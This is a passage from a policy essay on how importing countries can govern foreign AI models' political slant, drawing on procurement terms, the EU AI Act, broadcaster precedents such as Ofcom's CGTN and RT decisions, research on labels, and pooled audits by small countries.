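- Exit: if the supplier doesn't correct a serious breach, the buyer can leave and the supplier helps with the move.

American officials already ask their own vendors for some of these terms. An exit clause gives a buyer less leverage if replacing the model would take six months, so a careful buyer would keep a second model tested and ready.

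Suppliers can give false answers about a model's origin, and these are hard to check. An engineer with access to the weights can measure how similar two models' parameters are. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used such a comparison to allege that Huawei had derived one of its Pangu models from Qwen, which Huawei denied. A contract that allows termination over a false declaration would at least give the supplier a reason to answer truthfully.

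Trade agreements can limit what a regulator may demand. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that includes Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam and Japan, restricts its members' ability to require access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code. The restriction exempts government procurement, so a ministry buying a model can ask for more than a regulator can require of every seller. Washington is also likely to object, because the American export order directs officials to look for foreign rules that hinder American AI.

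A country could extend the same idea to products the government doesn't buy by requiring every company that offers a widely used assistant to publish a local specification for how the assistant should handle disputed politics. The company would write the rules, and the government would only check that they exist and that the product follows them. If officials wrote the rules, the country would have something close to China's content standard.

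Bans are the least precise option. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025 on security grounds, a few days after Italy's data protection authority acted against the app. Neither measure stopped anyone from running DeepSeek's weights through another company's service. A narrow ban can make sense where officials have no time to test a model, or where a wrong answer would do serious damage. A general ban on a country's models would also make it harder for users to notice slant in the remaining models, because they could no longer compare them with the banned ones.

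### What the EU AI Act asks about origins

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, which gives regulators someone to contact. Open-source developers are exempt from the representative and documentation duties unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary.

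In the European Commission's template for that summary, developers list the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10 percent. A reader could look for state media among them, but would miss most of the copied text that Waight and colleagues found, because it was on other sites.

The rules on derivatives are looser. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a model developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. AI Singapore's additional training of Qwen3-32B was about a hundredth of that threshold, measured by the amount of text. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form on which developers list the earlier models a model is based on, but the form is for regulators and business customers. The act requires that users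 be told they are talking to a machine but gives them no general right to learn whose model it is.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require models to be politically balanced. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but that category wouldn't cover a general assistant that happens to answer a question about a candidate. A slanted essay on Xinjiang or Guantánamo would usually be lawful. The confidential specifications that developers send to the AI Office under Measure 7.1 don't change this.

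The act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. Recalling an open-weight model would only stop new official downloads.

### How countries have treated foreign state broadcasters

For years, democracies have used several legal tests to decide how to treat foreign state media, and some of these tests fit a privately built AI model much better than others.

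In February 2021 Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, withdrew the Chinese channel CGTN's licence because of who controlled the channel. British law requires a licence holder to control the licensed service, and it disqualifies bodies that a political organisation controls. Ofcom found that the licence holder, Star China Media, distributed CGTN's programmes but had no editorial responsibility for them. CGTN proposed transferring the licence to another company, but Ofcom refused, partly because the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled that company.

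The first half of that test suits AI well. A local firm that only resells access to a foreign model resembles Star China Media, because it can't correct the answers it sells. An importing country could require that the company accountable to it be able to change the product. The second half fits Abu Dhabi's state-owned institute but not Alibaba or OpenAI, which are owned largely by private investors. A Chinese developer can be bound by the party's content rules even if no party official runs it.

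Ofcom revoked the licence of Russia's RT in March 2022 on a different ground, that the licensee was not "fit and proper" to hold it. Ofcom had 29 investigations open into the impartiality of RT's coverage of the invasion of Ukraine. It also took into account RT's funding by the Russian state and new Russian laws that in effect criminalised reporting that departed from the official account. Under those laws, RT could hardly comply with British rules without committing a crime in Russia.

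That last point also applies to a hosted Chinese model, whose developer is in the same position on subjects such as Tiananmen, but not to a copy of the weights that a foreign company has retrained and runs itself. Ofcom could apply the test only because broadcasters need a licence. A country that wanted to apply it to chatbots would first have to license them, which would give its officials power over every model, foreign or domestic.

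In March 2022 the EU banned RT and Sputnik, another Russian outlet, through sanctions rather than through media regulators. It argued that Russia's leadership permanently controlled the outlets, directly or indirectly, and used them for propaganda supporting the war. RT France sued, but in July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld the ban as a lawful and proportionate limit on free expression, partly because it was temporary. Few AI models would meet those conditions, because governments rarely have that kind of control over a private developer and most of a model's answers have nothing to do with a war. A total ban would therefore be much harder to justify as proportionate.

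American law relies on disclosure. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal. Agents must register, report their activities and label their material. The company behind RT America registered in November 2017 under pressure from the Justice Department, and CGTN America followed in 2019.

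This test doesn't depend on ownership, so it could cover a private company. If a government official asked a developer to soften its model's answers about a war and the developer agreed to do so for that government, a law of this kind in the importing country might require the developer to register. Someone would first have to discover the request. The test also fits badly when no one made a request, such as when a developer unknowingly trained on state media. Airbnb doesn't act at China's request when it runs Qwen, so its use of the model alone shouldn't make it a foreign agent.

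Platforms set their own criteria for labelling state-linked media. In 2018 YouTube began labelling channels that receive government or public funding, while Facebook's 2020 labels covered outlets under a government's editorial control. The difference between funding and control matters. In April 2023 Twitter labelled the American radio network NPR "state-affiliated", although its own policy had cited NPR as an example of an outlet with editorial independence. NPR stopped posting, and Twitter soon removed all such labels.

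A label for AI models would have the same problem. "State-promoted" would apply to a designated American model, a filed Chinese one and Mistral's Le Chat, although the three governments have very different powers over the models' answers. Users would learn more from a short statement of who owns the developer, which government funds or promotes it, and whether a law dictates what the model may say.

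### Do labels change what readers trust?

Labels can work if people see them. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross (2020) showed Americans an RT video containing election misinformation, with and without a notice about its Russian funding. The notice reduced the video's effect, but only when it was too prominent to miss.

Readers also respond to the country on the label. In experiments with Facebook posts, Patricia Moravec and colleagues found that labels put people off state media from countries they viewed badly, such as Russia and China, but not from Canada. That may be sensible if readers know which governments lie, but the label may also mostly remind people of opinions they already hold. Someone in Jakarta who distrusts Washington could dismiss an American model's accurate answer and accept a false one from a model whose sponsor they like.

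Evidence from real platforms points the same way but is harder to interpret. NewsGuard found that engagement with Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media on Twitter rose by 70 percent in the 90 days after Twitter removed the labels. Twitter had also stopped limiting how widely it recommended those accounts, so the increase can't be attributed solely to the removal of the labels.

People may find AI answers harder to discount than a video. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) told some readers that an AI had written a policy message. Nearly all of them believed the label, but the message persuaded them as much as it did other readers. That label disclosed AI authorship rather than government sponsorship, and nobody seems to have tested a sponsorship label on a chatbot over weeks of use. If Nassetta and Gross's result holds for chatbots, a notice beside an answer about the sponsor should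 work better than a line in the terms of service.

### When the importing government is the censor

A government could use any of the powers described so far to make foreign models flatter it. This is the most serious objection to giving importers any role, and the risk is real. In February 2024, when asked whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, Google's Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. An Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law. Within days, the government advised platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models to Indian users. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after an outcry. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan.

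A government that wants to censor a model could use a right to audit to find unwelcome answers faster. It could also turn a local specification into a list of forbidden subjects. A developer might then apply that list everywhere to save trouble, which would spread one country's speech law abroad, as the Oversight Board fears.

An importing country can require a company to disclose facts about its model without requiring the model to give particular answers. Making the company name its base model, publish its specification and report government requests gives officials no power to change what the model says about a massacre or an election. Users can read the disclosures and draw their own conclusions. A company can also meet many countries' disclosure rules at once, but it can't give one answer about Kashmir that satisfies both India and Pakistan.

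Disclosure is safer, but governments have abused it too. Russia's 2012 law on "foreign agents" began by requiring organisations with foreign funding to register, and officials defended it by pointing to the American act. The Russian law stigmatised human rights groups and drove many to close, and in 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it violated their freedom of association. The American plan to name companies that use Chinese AI is far milder, but it too singles out one country to discourage use of its products.

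Some limits would make it harder for an importing government to abuse a disclosure duty. The duty should list the exact facts to disclose and apply equally to foreign and domestic models. Courts should be able to review any penalty, and no penalty should depend on which political view the model expressed. The importing government's own requests should appear in the same public log as the exporter's. A government that refuses to log its requests probably wants control more than honesty. None of these limits will restrain a government that ignores its courts, and users there may be better off with a foreign model that their officials can't control.

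### Sharing audits between small countries

Few small countries have the resources to test every imported model. At two minutes an answer, one person needs 32 hours to rate the answers to 320 questions asked three times each, for a single model in a single language. Suppose ten countries, each with a different national language, want to check the same five models in English and in their own language. Working separately, they would run 100 tests, which take 3,200 hours. Sharing the English results would cut this to 55 tests and 1,760 hours. Countries with a common language such as Malay, Arabic or Spanish would save more time by sharing those results too.

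Pooling also gives importing countries more leverage, because a developer can ignore a request for access from one small market more easily than a request from ten. Members can also supply raters from countries on different sides of a dispute, which makes it harder for any one government to use the audit mainly to look for insults to itself.

Importing countries could share the work of testing AI models, as they already do with medicines. The World Health Organization assesses drugs and vaccines through its prequalification programme, and countries with small regulators rely on the results instead of repeating the work. Southeast Asia already has some of the expertise to do this for AI. AI Singapore's linguists and native speakers adapt language tests for the region, and they could also translate and check questions about politics.

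ASEAN works by consensus, and its members disagree about the South China Sea and tolerate very different amounts of criticism. If every member had to approve the questions, the audit might leave out the Thai monarchy, Myanmar's army and every maritime claim. A voluntary group could avoid this by agreeing only on the method and a shared set of questions that differ only in the country they name. Each member would then add its own questions. The group would publish all the results without a joint verdict, so that no government could veto a finding about itself or its allies.
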